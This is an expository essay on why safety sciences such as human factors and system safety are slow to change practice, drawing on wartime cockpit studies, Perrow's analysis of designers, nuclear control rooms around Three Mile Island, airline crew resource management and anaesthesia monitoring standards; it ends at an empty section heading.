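# Why safety sciences struggle to change practice in fast-moving technical fields

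## What the safety sciences are and what it means to adopt them

The safety sciences study how hazardous work goes wrong and how to make it go wrong less often. The term covers human factors, system safety and the organisational study of accidents. Human factors, also called ergonomics, studies how people interact with the rest of a system and designs equipment, tasks and organisations to suit them. System safety is an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system and looks for hazards before accidents happen. The organisational study of accidents examines how rules, budgets and purchasing decisions create the conditions for failure long before anyone uses the equipment.

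Human factors and system safety developed through work on American military aircraft and missiles in the 1940s and 1950s. Their methods have since spread to hospitals, car makers, software companies and, recently, AI developers. Some fields adopted the methods decades late, some adopted only part of them, and some adopted little more than the vocabulary.

### The confusable cockpit controls

In 1943 the US Army Air Forces asked Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at Wright Field, why the crews of certain aircraft kept retracting the wheels just after landing. They meant to raise the flaps, the hinged surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. Roscoe (1997) writes in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* that Chapanis immediately noticed that the two controls were side by side and were in most cases identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport the controls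 were well apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. The wartime fix was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a small wedge on the end of the flap control, so that crews could tell them apart by touch. Roscoe reports that crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels after landing, and that the shaped controls became standard worldwide after the war.

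Roscoe wrote this half a century later, largely from memory, and he puts no numbers on the change, so the details call for some caution. Two other Wright Field psychologists, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, produced stronger evidence just after the war. One of their studies covered 460 errors in operating controls, and the other covered 270 errors in reading instruments.

For *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, the psychologists Fitts and Jones (1947) asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or had watched someone else make. The accounts were anonymous, and they kept only detailed ones from the pilot concerned or an eyewitness. The most common specific error, with 36 cases, was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet. The errors were not confined to any one class of pilot or level of experience, and Fitts and Jones concluded that proper instrument design should be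 able to eliminate most of them. In *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, Fitts (1947) shows how serious such a misreading could be with a story from an interview. A cadet in a spin, who had instructions to bail out at 3,000 feet, misread 13,000 as 3,000 and jumped, and the Air Forces lost the aeroplane.

The study of cockpit controls began with a complaint, quoted by Walsh (2022) in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, that engineers were customarily responsible for preventing mechanical failures, while pilots' errors were left to the people in charge of selection, training and operations. Nobody was responsible for asking whether the engineers' design had caused a pilot's error. Fitts and Jones investigated this question and found that practically all pilots, however skilled, sometimes made mistakes with cockpit controls. They wanted standard layouts, simpler controls,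 controls arranged in order of use, and interlocks, which block an action at the wrong moment.

A newspaper report of the time, evidently on the same study, gives the proportions. In half the errors the pilot operated the wrong control, and confusion of flaps and wheels alone made up one error in eight. In nearly a fifth the pilot moved a control too far, too little or too slowly, and in nearly another fifth forgot to do something. The article, titled *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, named more training as the next big move for safety. The study therefore reached the public under the label "pilot error", which it was meant to correct.

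Pilots' voluntary accounts can show which mistakes exist, but not how often each one happens per flight or how many end in a crash. An experiment by Joseph Weitz, which Fitts printed in his volume, avoids part of this problem. Weitz had people pull one of four controls on a mock-up column in response to patterns of coloured lights. After a short rest, some of them continued with the controls in new positions. When each knob had its own shape and colour, moving the knobs made no statistically significant difference to the number of correct responses. When the knobs all looked and felt alike, moving them caused a large, statistically significant drop. People therefore carry habits over to a new layout, and distinctive knobs protect against the resulting errors. Weitz varied colour together with shape, so the experiment cannot show how much touch alone contributes.

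### System safety and the study of organisations

System safety began with unpiloted missiles, unlike human factors, which began with people operating machines. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), each designer, manager and engineer on the Atlas and Titan ballistic missiles of the 1950s was responsible for the reliability of his own component, and problems where components met went unnoticed until it was too late. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within eighteen months of the missiles becoming operational. The Air Force had attributed most accidents to pilot error, which could not explain explosions in missiles that had no pilot.

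The lesson the engineers drew is that reliable parts do not add up to a safe system. A valve can open exactly when its maker intended and still cause a disaster, if whoever wrote the fuelling procedure assumed that it would be shut. Somebody therefore has to answer for the whole, and that person's main instrument is hazard analysis, a structured search, before an accident, for the ways a system could reach a dangerous state. (STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is one such method. A safety case is a later relative: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.)

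Researchers who study accidents in organisations look for causes further from the equipment. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. In the official account, the helicopter pilots seemed partly at fault because they were on the wrong radio frequency. An independent account found that the pilots were following orders, because the American commander had exempted them from the radio rules to deal with a different safety concern.

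Purchasing can do the same kind of damage. *The science of human factors* (Russ, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2013) describes a hospital that buys infusion pumps to suit its anaesthetists, who sit with the pump at eye level. The hospital then sends the same model to the emergency department, where it hangs on a bed rail at waist height. A nurse or doctor viewing it from that angle presses the wrong key, and the patient gets a hundred times the intended dose.

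In each of these cases the investigator looks for causes in design and organisation before blaming the person at the controls. The safety sciences share this approach, which does not assume that people are faultless. Russ and colleagues consider error inevitable, so they call trying to eliminate it futile and prefer systems that can tolerate it.

### Strong and weak fixes

If the causes lie in the design, the remedies should change the design. A strong fix changes equipment or the system so that an error is harder to make or does less harm, while a weak fix relies on training, reminders and rules.

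Nurses lift heavy people out of bed every day, as do many families at home. A course in how to lift is a weaker way to prevent injuries than a hoist, a height-adjustable bed and enough floor space to use them. *State of science* (Hignett, Carayon and colleagues, 2013) examined the systematic reviews of this problem in hospitals. It reports strong evidence that programmes built mainly on lifting technique change neither how staff work nor how often they get hurt, and moderate evidence that programmes combining several measures, based on a risk assessment, reduce injuries. One of the reviews also found no benefit from training combined with lifting equipment, so supplying a hoist and teaching staff to operate it is probably not enough.

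Russ and colleagues recommend training for learning a new device, for manual skills such as inserting a catheter, and for rehearsing emergencies. They expect little from it when many different people make the same error, when staff have already had the course and the problem persists, or when the message amounts to "be more vigilant". Similarly, Fitts said in 1947 that minor design changes frequently improved performance more than months of intensive training or careful selection of operators.

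According to Roscoe, organisations keep choosing the weak fix because the managers who run an operation can change selection and training far more readily than design, even though design makes the greatest and most abrupt differences. A chief pilot can order a course next week but needs the manufacturer for a new cockpit.

### Four grades of adoption

A field can therefore do a lot of safety work and still have adopted very little of what the safety sciences offer. It helps to distinguish four grades of adoption.

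The lowest level of adoption is to adopt only the words. People in the field talk about systems, human factors or safety culture but keep working as before. Hignett and colleagues write that many healthcare professionals took up "the systems rhetoric without really understanding what a system is". Russ and colleagues even found medical papers that used "human factors" to mean people's failings, which is the explanation the discipline exists to get away from.

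Next, a field adopts the tools, such as checklists, incident forms and hazard analysis templates. These are easy to copy because they look simpler than they are. Russ and colleagues describe a study of errors in emergency departments that was presented as human factors work. It used a fixed-answer survey and a review of patients' charts, overlooked the design of the technology, and implied that hospitals needed more nurses to catch the mistakes.

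A field reaches the third grade of adoption when its organisations employ embedded specialists, who are qualified safety scientists working alongside practitioners every day. Most human factors professionals have graduate degrees in the subject, and Russ and colleagues doubt that anyone can acquire the expertise in a brief workshop.

At the highest grade, those specialists have a say over design or release. They can get a control moved, or hold a product back until someone has dealt with a hazard.

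An organization can employ specialists without giving them a say in its decisions, as Wright Field illustrates. The Psychology Branch that Fitts headed from 1945 had a full professional staff and was in the same division as the engineers. He lists its activities as research, coordinating university projects, consultation and liaison, with no mention of approving designs. When Fitts and Jones finished the instrument study, they recommended that the laboratories responsible for aircraft and equipment review the study's ten suggestions, which the engineers could decline.

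A field that takes up only a discipline's words or tools, without the expertise, authority or redesign that made them work elsewhere, has adopted it in name only. Fields do not have to pass through the grades in order. If Roscoe's account is right, Chapanis got controls changed on several types of aircraft as the only psychologist on the base. The grades also do not measure safety. A field could give specialists a veto and still find that their methods do not prevent accidents, so whether the methods work needs separate evidence.

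### Barriers, and the difficulty of fast-moving fields

Several explanations compete for why fields stop at a low grade.

- Cost: the people who would pay for a redesign are often not the people whom the existing design hurts.
- Professional identity: practitioners who regard safe work as a mark of their own skill may not welcome outsiders into their professional jurisdiction, meaning their recognised claim to define and solve a certain kind of problem.
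- Standards of evidence: a field that trusts one kind of proof, such as the randomised trial, may not accept the observations and accident analyses on which safety scientists rely.
- Loss of content in translation: a method can shed the part that made it work as it passes from specialists to summaries, courses and forms.
- Speed of change: the equipment and the work may alter faster than anyone can study them.

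Safety scientists may also be to blame themselves, because they have had trouble explaining their field from the start. In *Lectures on Men and Machines*, Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947) counted half a dozen names for their field and admitted they had a hard time telling design engineers, their "potential customers", what it was about.

The safety sciences are hardest to adopt in fast-moving fields, first because research takes time. Fitts and Jones concluded that better instruments could remove most reading errors, but added that the redesign would have to wait for a great deal of further research. Chapanis and colleagues judged that much of the wartime work on men and machines had begun too late to do any real good. Aircraft at least stayed in service for years, but when a company replaces its product every few months, a careful study may describe something that nobody uses any more.

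The other problem is the shortage of accidents to learn from. Fitts and Jones could collect hundreds of errors because many pilots had flown similar aircraft, made the same mistakes and lived to describe them. The missile engineers had four explosions and no survivors' accounts of being confused by a switch. With so little history, people can only reason about hazards in advance, and practitioners can fairly ask how anyone knows a hazard is real before it has hurt someone.

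Knowledge from older technologies helps with new ones, up to a point. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the two wartime classifications to mistakes people make with cars and computers. The categories for control errors carried over well, and the errors in cars and computers looked very similar. The categories for misreading instruments carried over less well. Anyone who applies such knowledge to a new technology has to find out which parts still hold by studying the equipment while it is still in use.

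## Equipment designers who ignored human factors engineers

The engineers at Wright Field could reject the psychologists' suggestions, and for decades afterwards designers in other industries could reject such advice too. In *The Organizational Context of Human Factors* (1982), a report for the US Navy that was published as a journal article in 1983, the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why they did this so often. He had in mind faults that a non-specialist could spot: designers gave two identical, side-by-side subsystems different control panels, put different scales on similar dials, and placed safety devices where hardly anyone could reach them.

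Perrow gave little weight to the explanation that designers did not know about human factors or looked down on it. He assumed that managers and professionals respond to what their superiors reward and punish. Top managers who cared about usable equipment could tell designers that the knowledge existed, require them to apply it, and promote those who did. If designers still ignored it, their superiors evidently did not mind, and Perrow wanted to know why.

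### Who pays for a bad design

The people who run a badly designed machine every day put up with the fatigue, confusion and accidents it causes. The engineer who designed it will probably never hear about these problems. Top managers hear little about them until late, perhaps after they have awarded the next contract. The operators' complaints sound self-serving to everyone else.

Managers who know about a fault may still judge it minor because they are rewarded for buying the newest, fastest and most powerful equipment. Perrow retells the journalist James Fallows's story of a fairly cheap fighter plane that was easy to fly and maintain. The Air Force bureaucracy spoiled it because it was rewarded for writing the most sophisticated, and so most expensive, specifications. Ground crews were held responsible for aircraft that could not fly, but nobody was held responsible for the cost overruns.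 Navy officers in design and procurement changed posts every two or three years, and equipment takes years to arrive, so an officer who approved a specification could be gone before anyone used the equipment. Electric utilities that ordered nuclear plants often had no technical experts of their own to question the vendor.

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality, and Perrow borrowed the term. His argument applies well beyond control panels. If one group decides how much safety to provide and a different group gets hurt when there is too little, the first group will tend to provide too little. This can happen even if the first group is neither ignorant nor callous, because it doesn't suffer the consequences unless a law, a customer or a superior makes it.

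Perrow's worst example was a new steam plant on about 100 Navy warships, which had double the old boiler pressure and was designed without human factors engineers. Six sailors ran each plant across four decks, with hundreds of gauges and even more valves. Some valves were mislabeled, and others sat behind hot pipes or under a heavy deck plate. The ships had 37 serious boiler explosions in five years. Perrow gives no figure for the older plants, so his account doesn't show how many explosions a better layout would have prevented. An admiral finally agreed to recommend that designers of the next fleet consult the Navy's human factors group, but the group could spare only eight people.

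Perrow offered an account of why designers behave as they do, but wrote that "most of this is conjecture." He knew of no systematic evidence, or even good case studies, and worked from published reports, visits and stories people told him.

### Design logic and operating logic

Rewards and engineering schools also affect what an engineer thinks a good design is. Perrow called the result "design logic" and contrasted it with "operating logic", his term for the qualities that matter to the people who run and repair the equipment.

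| Design logic | Operating logic |
|---|---|
| A clean layout | Easy maintenance |
| New designs and the latest equipment | Proven designs and familiar equipment |
| Compactness | Easy access to controls and information |
| Work that can go to subcontractors | Subsystems that are compatible |
| Off-the-shelf gauges and controls | Legible controls that differ by function |
| A single-purpose source for each piece of information | Several ways to confirm a piece of information |
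| Information about each subsystem | Information about the whole system |

Designers aim for a low capital cost, which, as Perrow noted, is hard to reconcile with their taste for the latest equipment. These are reasonable goals for an engineer, but standard switches bought in bulk all feel the same, which led wartime aircrews to retract their wheels by mistake after landing. And if a ship's machinery is packed too tightly, a sailor may need a ladder and a torch to read a gauge.

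The last two rows matter most in an emergency. An engineer responsible for one pump can easily supply a dial that shows what the pump is doing. But the operator wants to know what the whole plant is doing, and needs a second way to check an unlikely reading. To provide both, the engineer would have to coordinate with the designers of all the other parts, and Perrow noted that it is easier and cheaper not to.

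He thought a few simple steps would narrow the gap: letting operators take part in design reviews, putting designers in contact with experienced operators, or making designers run their own equipment for a while. He called these steps "drastic", in quotation marks, presumably because he expected companies to see them that way.

### Why the specialists lost arguments

Human factors engineers can argue for operating logic within a company, but Perrow thought they were badly placed to win. They were few, probably well under 10,000 in the United States, so they had few contacts elsewhere in their companies to warn them of opportunities or threats. They had hardly any money or staff to use as they saw fit. Much of their knowledge was hard to quantify, so they argued from examples and common sense with colleagues who trusted numbers.

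Human factors engineers also hurt their standing by defending operators, whom most organisations blamed for failures. Perrow thought that investigators often wrote down "operator error" just because no equipment had broken. He preferred the tennis term "forced errors" for mistakes that the design had made hard to avoid. A manager who already thought the operators careless could easily think that an engineer who talked this way was making excuses for them.

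Boeing was one of the better employers in this respect. A sizeable team of human factors specialists worked with the designers of the 757 and 767 flight decks from the beginning, and the people Perrow talked to thought this had a considerable, favourable effect. Even so, a navigation radio receiver for the 767 reached nearly final form with knobs that were very hard to turn.

The human factors engineer told the designers that the knobs were too stiff and that others in the cockpit turned more easily. The designers rejected this claim because the engineer had only tried the knobs by hand. The engineer then ran a test, which showed that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn the knob. The designers rejected that as well. So the engineer spent considerable time measuring the force needed to turn control knobs on Boeing's 727, 737 and 747, and presented the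 figures formally. The new knobs were significantly stiffer than those on the older aircraft, and the designers finally agreed there was a problem. By then Boeing had already ordered the equipment, and an informal estimate put the cost of the problem at about half a million dollars.

Perrow's conclusion that design engineers respond to quantitative data and overlook what is obvious without it can't be quite right, because the strength test had already given them rather alarming numbers. The final presentation added a comparison with knobs that Boeing had already put into service, so perhaps the designers needed a standard they already accepted more than a measurement. This is a single story that Perrow heard at Boeing, and he does not give the designers' side. But it suggests that incentives are only part of the explanation, since Boeing had good reason to care about its cockpits and had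 hired the right people early.

### Nuclear control rooms before Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry is a better test of the argument because specialists inspected its control rooms before and after a famous accident. In the mid-1970s the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, paid the aerospace company Lockheed to review five representative control rooms. For the review, Seminara, Gonzalez and Parsons used checklists, watched operators at work, interviewed them and their trainers, and analysed past errors. Their report, *Human Factors Review of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Design* (1976), suggested many improvements and recommended that the industry adopt detailed human factors standards.

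Some of the Lockheed team later described the defects, and what to do about them, in the article *Human Factors Engineering Enhancement of Nuclear Power-Plant Control Rooms* (Seminara, Pack and colleagues, 1980). On some panels, operators had to hunt for the right control among large arrays of identical ones. Some chart recorders carried twice as many measurements as their makers had intended. An operator might wait four minutes for a particular reading, and equipment could suffer irreversible damage in that time.

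Operators had been fixing the designs themselves. Some painted troublesome controls different colours or swapped knobs for ones of a different shape, which is more or less what Chapanis had done in 1943. According to Seminara and colleagues, they usually did this after a mishap or when they noticed a fault, and not very consistently. This fits Perrow's account well, because the people who suffered from the design knew what was wrong with it but could change only the paint and the knobs.

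On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. Human factors specialists from the Essex Corporation investigated for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. They built a full-scale mock-up of the control room from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through their actions during the first 150 minutes of the accident.

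*Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) found that a short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels. The displays on three important sub-panels failed 91% of the applicable human factors criteria. Malone and colleagues called human factors planning for the plant "virtually nonexistent" and concluded that the errors came from poor equipment, information, procedures and training, not from deficient operators.

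Essex was a human factors firm, so its specialists were likely to find human factors problems. They also blamed several things, so their study does not show that a better panel alone would have saved the reactor. But the President's Commission on the accident likewise listed control room design among the causes of the operators' mistakes.

The most useful evidence for Perrow's argument is the Essex team's comparison with two other plants of the same period, Calvert Cliffs and Oconee. Malone and colleagues found that the designers of those plants had planned the panels around the operator, and that people and equipment worked together better as a result. Better control rooms were therefore possible at the time, and some companies chose to build them.

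### What changed after 1979

After the accident, senior leaders had to deal with poor control rooms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told every plant to review its control room against human factors guidelines and correct significant deficiencies (quoted in Mallory, Fleger and colleagues, 1980, *Human Engineering Guide to Control Room Evaluation*). Utilities improved their training and emergency procedures, acquired simulators, and installed displays summarising the reactor's state. Some hired human factors specialists.

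Existing control rooms could be improved only to a limited extent. About 70 plants were running, and a larger number had control boards already designed or partly assembled. Seminara and colleagues explained that a utility had little or no opportunity to move or rewire instruments. It could add lines around related controls, clearer labels, coloured bands on dials and covers over switches that people knocked by accident. The researchers expected these changes to help considerably, but not to make up for leaving the operator out of the original design.

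Nine years after the accident, a National Academies panel reviewed what the industry still needed to learn (*Human Factors Research and Nuclear Safety*, 1988). Its chair, the psychologist Neville Moray, presented the results to the regulator in May 1988 (transcript in Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Briefing on NAS Human Factor Recommendations*, 1988). In his expert judgement, the work on control rooms was extremely valuable and had brought significant improvements, but he offered no measurements.

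The National Academies panel mainly criticized the industry for treating the accident as only a fault in the control room and applying "purely technical solutions to human problems". Management, maintenance, shift patterns and regulation also affect whether operators make mistakes, but these had received much less attention.

Shift work is the clearest case. Researchers already knew enough about which schedules leave people exhausted to help the operators without further study, yet the plants used almost every shift pattern imaginable. Some operators wrote to the panel begging it to do something, and said that when they complained, their managers told them to get used to it.

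The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own human factors research programme had also collapsed. It had produced about 125 reports since 1979, but most of its staff had left for other jobs. Moray warned at the Commission's briefing that utilities would conclude that they need not bother with human factors either. The remaining work came under managers responsible for reliability, and he wanted a separate human factors branch with its own budget. He compared the existing arrangement to putting a human factors branch in charge of the physics of reactor cooling, which he doubted the agency would ever do.

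Moray also offered two explanations that have little to do with incentives. The first is that engineers seldom came across human factors because universities did not make them study it. Perrow had dismissed a similar explanation, and could reply that a company can always send its engineers on a course. The second, Moray admitted, is that much of the research failed to convince the industry. University researchers simplified their experiments for rigour, so much that utilities no longer saw any resemblance to a power station. More realistic experiments would have needed simulators, which the utilities had booked for training almost around the clock.

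The engineer Richard Hornick was gloomier than Moray. In 1981 he helped the Human Factors Society draw up a long-range plan for the regulator, and he kept hearing that human factors was "just common sense". He had seen one panel on which the word "pump" appeared in four different forms, and another on which red meant emergency, warning and normal. In *Dreams, Design, and Destiny*, written after the Chernobyl accident, Hornick thought the standing of human factors might be nearly as bad as before Three Mile Island, or perhaps a bit better. Both men may have been right, since Hornick was talking about attitudes and Moray about panels. Hornick also thought that some of his colleagues gave up too easily.

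### Why airlines should do better, and what Perrow proposed

Perrow expected airlines and aircraft makers to give human factors more attention, because bad designs hurt their business. Airlines can choose between aircraft, and passengers between airlines, whereas sailors and most electricity customers have no choice. Independent investigators examine crashes, and victims sue. The cargo door on McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 could look safely shut when it was not, and the company suffered after one blew open as the aircraft climbed.

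Pilots are also harder to blame than boiler crews because they have high status, good pay and a union that can afford its own investigations. Perrow cites the Air New Zealand jet that flew into Mount Erebus in Antarctica. The official finding blamed the pilots, but a later inquiry overturned it and blamed the airline. Operators at nuclear and chemical plants had less training, less pay and less influence, although their mistakes could do more harm. Perrow still lists confusing altimeters, which Fitts and Jones had complained about in 1947, among aviation's remaining problems.

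Perrow proposed two sorts of remedy for other industries. The direct ones would give human factors engineers some power. Contracts would require suppliers to certify that they had considered human factors and to explain how, and a human factors engineer would have to sign off relevant designs. Operators would be able to post a short anonymous questionnaire about the equipment, and designers would know this. Perrow expected designers and suppliers to resist and evade such rules for three or four years, until they believed that management was serious.

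The indirect remedies target status and habit. He advised managers to seat the specialists near the designers, send promising designers to work with them for a while, invite a specialist to meetings about specifications even if she says nothing, and, finally, "marry one." He also wanted the specialists to stay together in groups of about seven, large enough to have an identity, rather than be scattered singly among the engineers.

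In nuclear power, the regulator ended up with the power to approve designs. By the early 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a human factors branch with its own chief, as Moray's panel had urged. The branch's planning remained weak for some time. The Commission's advisers called an earlier plan for this work more a catalogue of activities than a plan (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1998). According to *Translating Human Factors Research to Regulatory Guidance in the Nuclear Industry* (2025), the Commission's human factors staff now review control room designs and modifications. Because these reviews are part of licensing, a utility cannot simply decline the staff's advice.

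## Airline crews and anaesthetists, who adopted human factors early

Airlines and anaesthetists began applying human factors without a regulator's order, whereas American nuclear plants reviewed their control rooms because a regulator told them to. From about 1980 airlines trained crews to catch one another's mistakes, and a few years later American anaesthetists agreed on rules for monitoring patients during surgery.

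### How crew resource management began

Airliners carry more than one pilot partly so that one can catch another's mistake. In the 1970s this safeguard repeatedly failed because captains ignored their crews' warnings or because junior members kept quiet about dangers they knew of. A review of jet accidents worldwide from 1968 to 1976 found more than 60 to which poor teamwork contributed significantly. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its crew dealt with a landing gear problem. Federal investigators faulted the captain for not accepting what his juniors told him and the flight engineer for not being assertive enough.

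In 1979, NASA held a workshop for the airlines on such accidents. The meeting produced the name "cockpit resource management", later changed to "crew resource management", for training that teaches crews to use all the people, information and equipment they have. Most histories of this training start with the workshop, according to *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999), but a few airlines had begun earlier. Pan American had started "crew concept training" after a series of accidents in the Pacific, as the Flight Safety Foundation (1995) recounts, and the US military had trained crews as teams in the 1950s.

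United launched the first comprehensive American course in 1981, with help from consultants who trained corporate managers. Pilots diagnosed their own management styles in an intensive seminar. Many courses of the time used games unrelated to flying, such as ranking the supplies a party stranded on the Moon would need. The courses taught general ways of dealing with people but did not clearly define what a pilot should do in a cockpit. Most pilots accepted the training, but some denounced it as "charm school" or as an attempt to manipulate their personalities.

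### Twenty years of rewriting the course

The airlines gradually replaced the management theory in their courses with material about flying. By the second NASA workshop in 1986, newer courses such as Delta's taught crews how to brief each other, make decisions, handle stress and break a chain of errors before it caused a crash. Pilots preferred these courses but still complained of "psycho-babble", singling out the word "synergy".

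In the early 1990s airlines added material on automated cockpits, special courses for new captains, and joint sessions for pilots and cabin crew. In 1990, eleven years after the workshop, the Federal Aviation Administration also introduced a voluntary scheme that let airlines design their own training. To take part, an airline had to teach crew resource management to every flight crew, let crews practise it on complete simulated flights, and build it into their technical training. Most large American airlines were moving to the scheme by the end of the decade.

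By then Helmreich and his colleagues at the University of Texas thought the courses had lost their purpose. When they asked crews what the training was for, a typical answer was that it made them work together better. Few mentioned that this was meant to reduce errors. So the Texas group proposed teaching the training as error management, on the assumption that everyone makes mistakes.

In one example, a pilot types the wrong position into the flight computer, which then steers the aircraft towards a mountain. A careful briefing on the approach may prevent the mistake. If it doesn't, the other pilot can catch the wrong entry by checking it before the computer acts on it. If both miss it, a crew that keeps comparing its actual position with the plan can still turn away in time.

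Error management also meant that airlines should stop punishing honest mistakes, so that crews would report them. American Airlines, with its pilots' union and the regulator, set up a confidential reporting scheme that received nearly 6,000 reports in two years. Since the early 2000s, courses have covered threats from outside the cockpit as well as the crew's own errors. Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues explain in *Whither CRM?* (2026) that the law now requires the training for pilots and cabin crew.

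### Whether crew training works

Airlines cannot judge the training by crashes, because crashes are too rare and the courses differ too much. Helmreich and colleagues thought that nobody would ever be able to draw strong conclusions from the accident rate, so they used questionnaires and observers who sat in the cockpit during ordinary flights, when the crew's licences were not at stake. The observers found that crews behaved as intended after training that included simulator practice and regular refreshers. Crews' attitudes also improved.

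The same researchers reported several disappointments. When they surveyed pilots again several years later, acceptance of the basic ideas had slipped, even among those who had taken refresher courses. A small group at every airline rejected the training outright, and remedial courses did little to change their minds. Many pilots ignored what they had been taught about automation, such as to fly by hand at busy moments instead of reprogramming the computer. American courses also worked badly in some other countries. A seminar may not get junior pilots to question a superior if they grew up believing that doing so is disrespectful.

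Helmreich's group helped to shape the courses it evaluated, so its favourable findings need independent support, which is limited. Pollitt and colleagues cite two large reviews, which also covered other industries. Trainees generally liked the courses and reported better attitudes and behaviour, but the reviewers could not determine whether organisations became safer. Crews who check each other's work plausibly crash less often, but this is still an inference from their behaviour.

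Another objection is that the training relies on the least powerful person in the room to fix a problem of unequal power. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, argue that telling juniors to speak up leaves the structure of authority unchanged. Their example comes from surgery, where a trainee who challenges a senior surgeon still needs that surgeon's letter of recommendation. Airlines also have this problem. Pollitt and colleagues cite a study in which many first officers hesitated to speak when the captain had not made it feel safe.

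Pollitt and colleagues, who include serving captains, also describe how the training can become a "checkbox" exercise. Some airlines teach it with recycled slides, or with online modules that pilots take alone even though the subject is teamwork. At many airlines, pilots still write the courses without help from specialists in human factors or teaching. After accidents, regulators have kept adding topics to the syllabus but have given little guidance on what to teach about them. So a field can adopt a method properly and later drift towards following it in name only.

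### An engineer among the anaesthetists

Jeffrey Cooper was an engineer in a bioengineering unit within the anaesthesia department at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. A young anaesthetist took him into operating theatres and pointed out what was wrong with the accepted ways of working. In a later memoir in *The APSF*, Cooper (2007) writes that he looked at the work with an eye that had "not been trained to accept the normalcy" of how people did it.

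For a study published in 1978, Cooper's team borrowed a method much like the one Fitts and Jones had used with pilots. They interviewed anaesthetists at one teaching hospital about preventable errors and equipment failures that had harmed a patient or could have. The 47 interviews yielded 359 incidents, and the team sorted the details into 23 categories to look for patterns.

Human error was involved in 82% of the incidents, and outright equipment failure in only 14%. Breathing tubes came apart, someone changed a gas flow by accident, or an anaesthetist picked up the wrong syringe. The team also blamed equipment design in many of the categories of human error, and found that inexperience, unfamiliar machines, haste, distraction and poor communication often contributed.

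Like Fitts and Jones, the researchers could tell only how common the errors were relative to one another. Findings from one hospital also might not apply to others. At the first hospital, a colleague who took over during an operation often noticed a problem, but early results from a second showed handovers causing as many incidents as they uncovered. The team went on to interview 139 people and collect accounts of more than 1,000 incidents. Cooper, Newbower and Kitz (1984) used these in *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* to propose ways of preventing and detecting errors.

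Anaesthetists had usually blamed mishaps on a lack of vigilance. But in at least a third of the incidents that Cooper's group studied, the anaesthetist was paying adequate attention and made some other mental error, according to APSF's *Accident Analysis Points Way to Greater Safety*. Urging these anaesthetists to be more vigilant would not have helped.

### From a television programme to a foundation

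Ellison Pierce, who became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists in 1984, headed one of the departments that took part in Cooper's research. He already worried about patients who died because a breathing tube had gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe and nobody noticed in time. In April 1982, ABC television broadcast a report on anaesthetic accidents. Pierce (2007) recalled in *Looking Back* that it announced that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage that year. Cooper remembers that many patients arriving for surgery the next day asked whether the anaesthetist would use an oxygen analyser, and that the honest answer was usually no.

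Pierce, Cooper and Richard Kitz, Cooper's head of department, organised an international meeting on preventable anaesthetic deaths in Boston in 1984. The meeting led to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. The anaesthetists' society gave $100,000, and two makers of anaesthetic equipment, one of them through its charitable foundation, matched it. The 40-member board included manufacturers and, despite a long professional rivalry, three nurse anaesthetists. The founders recruited Arthur Keats to oversee research grants. He doubted that anyone could do credible research on safety, and Cooper writes that they needed him "to be sure we didn't fool ourselves." A grand symposium attracted almost nobody, but the foundation sent its newsletter free to everyone who gave anaesthetics and campaigned hard for new monitoring equipment.

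### Standards with a lawsuit behind them

Anaesthetists made up 3% of Harvard's medical faculty in the early 1980s but accounted for more than 12% of its malpractice payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). After the university's own malpractice insurer began asking questions, a committee under John Eichhorn wrote minimum monitoring standards and made them mandatory in all nine teaching hospitals. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1986) reported that the committee had expected resistance but saw none.

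In October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards modelled on Harvard's. The first rule required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout the anaesthetic. Until then some practitioners had left patients on a ventilator while they took a break or fetched supplies. Others did crosswords, looking up every five minutes or so to write down the readings. Practitioners now also had to monitor the patient's oxygen, breathing and circulation continuously, and have a means of measuring temperature. An analyser had to check that the gas contained oxygen, and an alarm had to sound if the ventilator became disconnected.

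At first, the committee only recommended two newer instruments. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin to measure how much oxygen the blood is carrying. A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out, which quickly reveals a misplaced breathing tube. The committee did not want to require devices that many hospitals could not yet get, so it waited until 1989 to require pulse oximetry and added capnography later.

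Eichhorn explains that the vote passed easily because the rules seemed obvious and most anaesthetists already did much of what was required. The rest now had a strong incentive to comply, because the society, like Harvard before it, had deliberately called its rules "standards of care" rather than guidelines. An anaesthetist who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient could expect to lose in court.

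Some equipment changes did not depend on vigilance. Long before these standards, manufacturers had begun to make the fittings for oxygen and nitrous oxide in different shapes, so that a cylinder of one would not fit the connection meant for the other. This is a strong fix because it works even when the anaesthetist is tired or hurried. An alarm is somewhat weaker, since someone still has to respond to it.

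### Paying less to be careful

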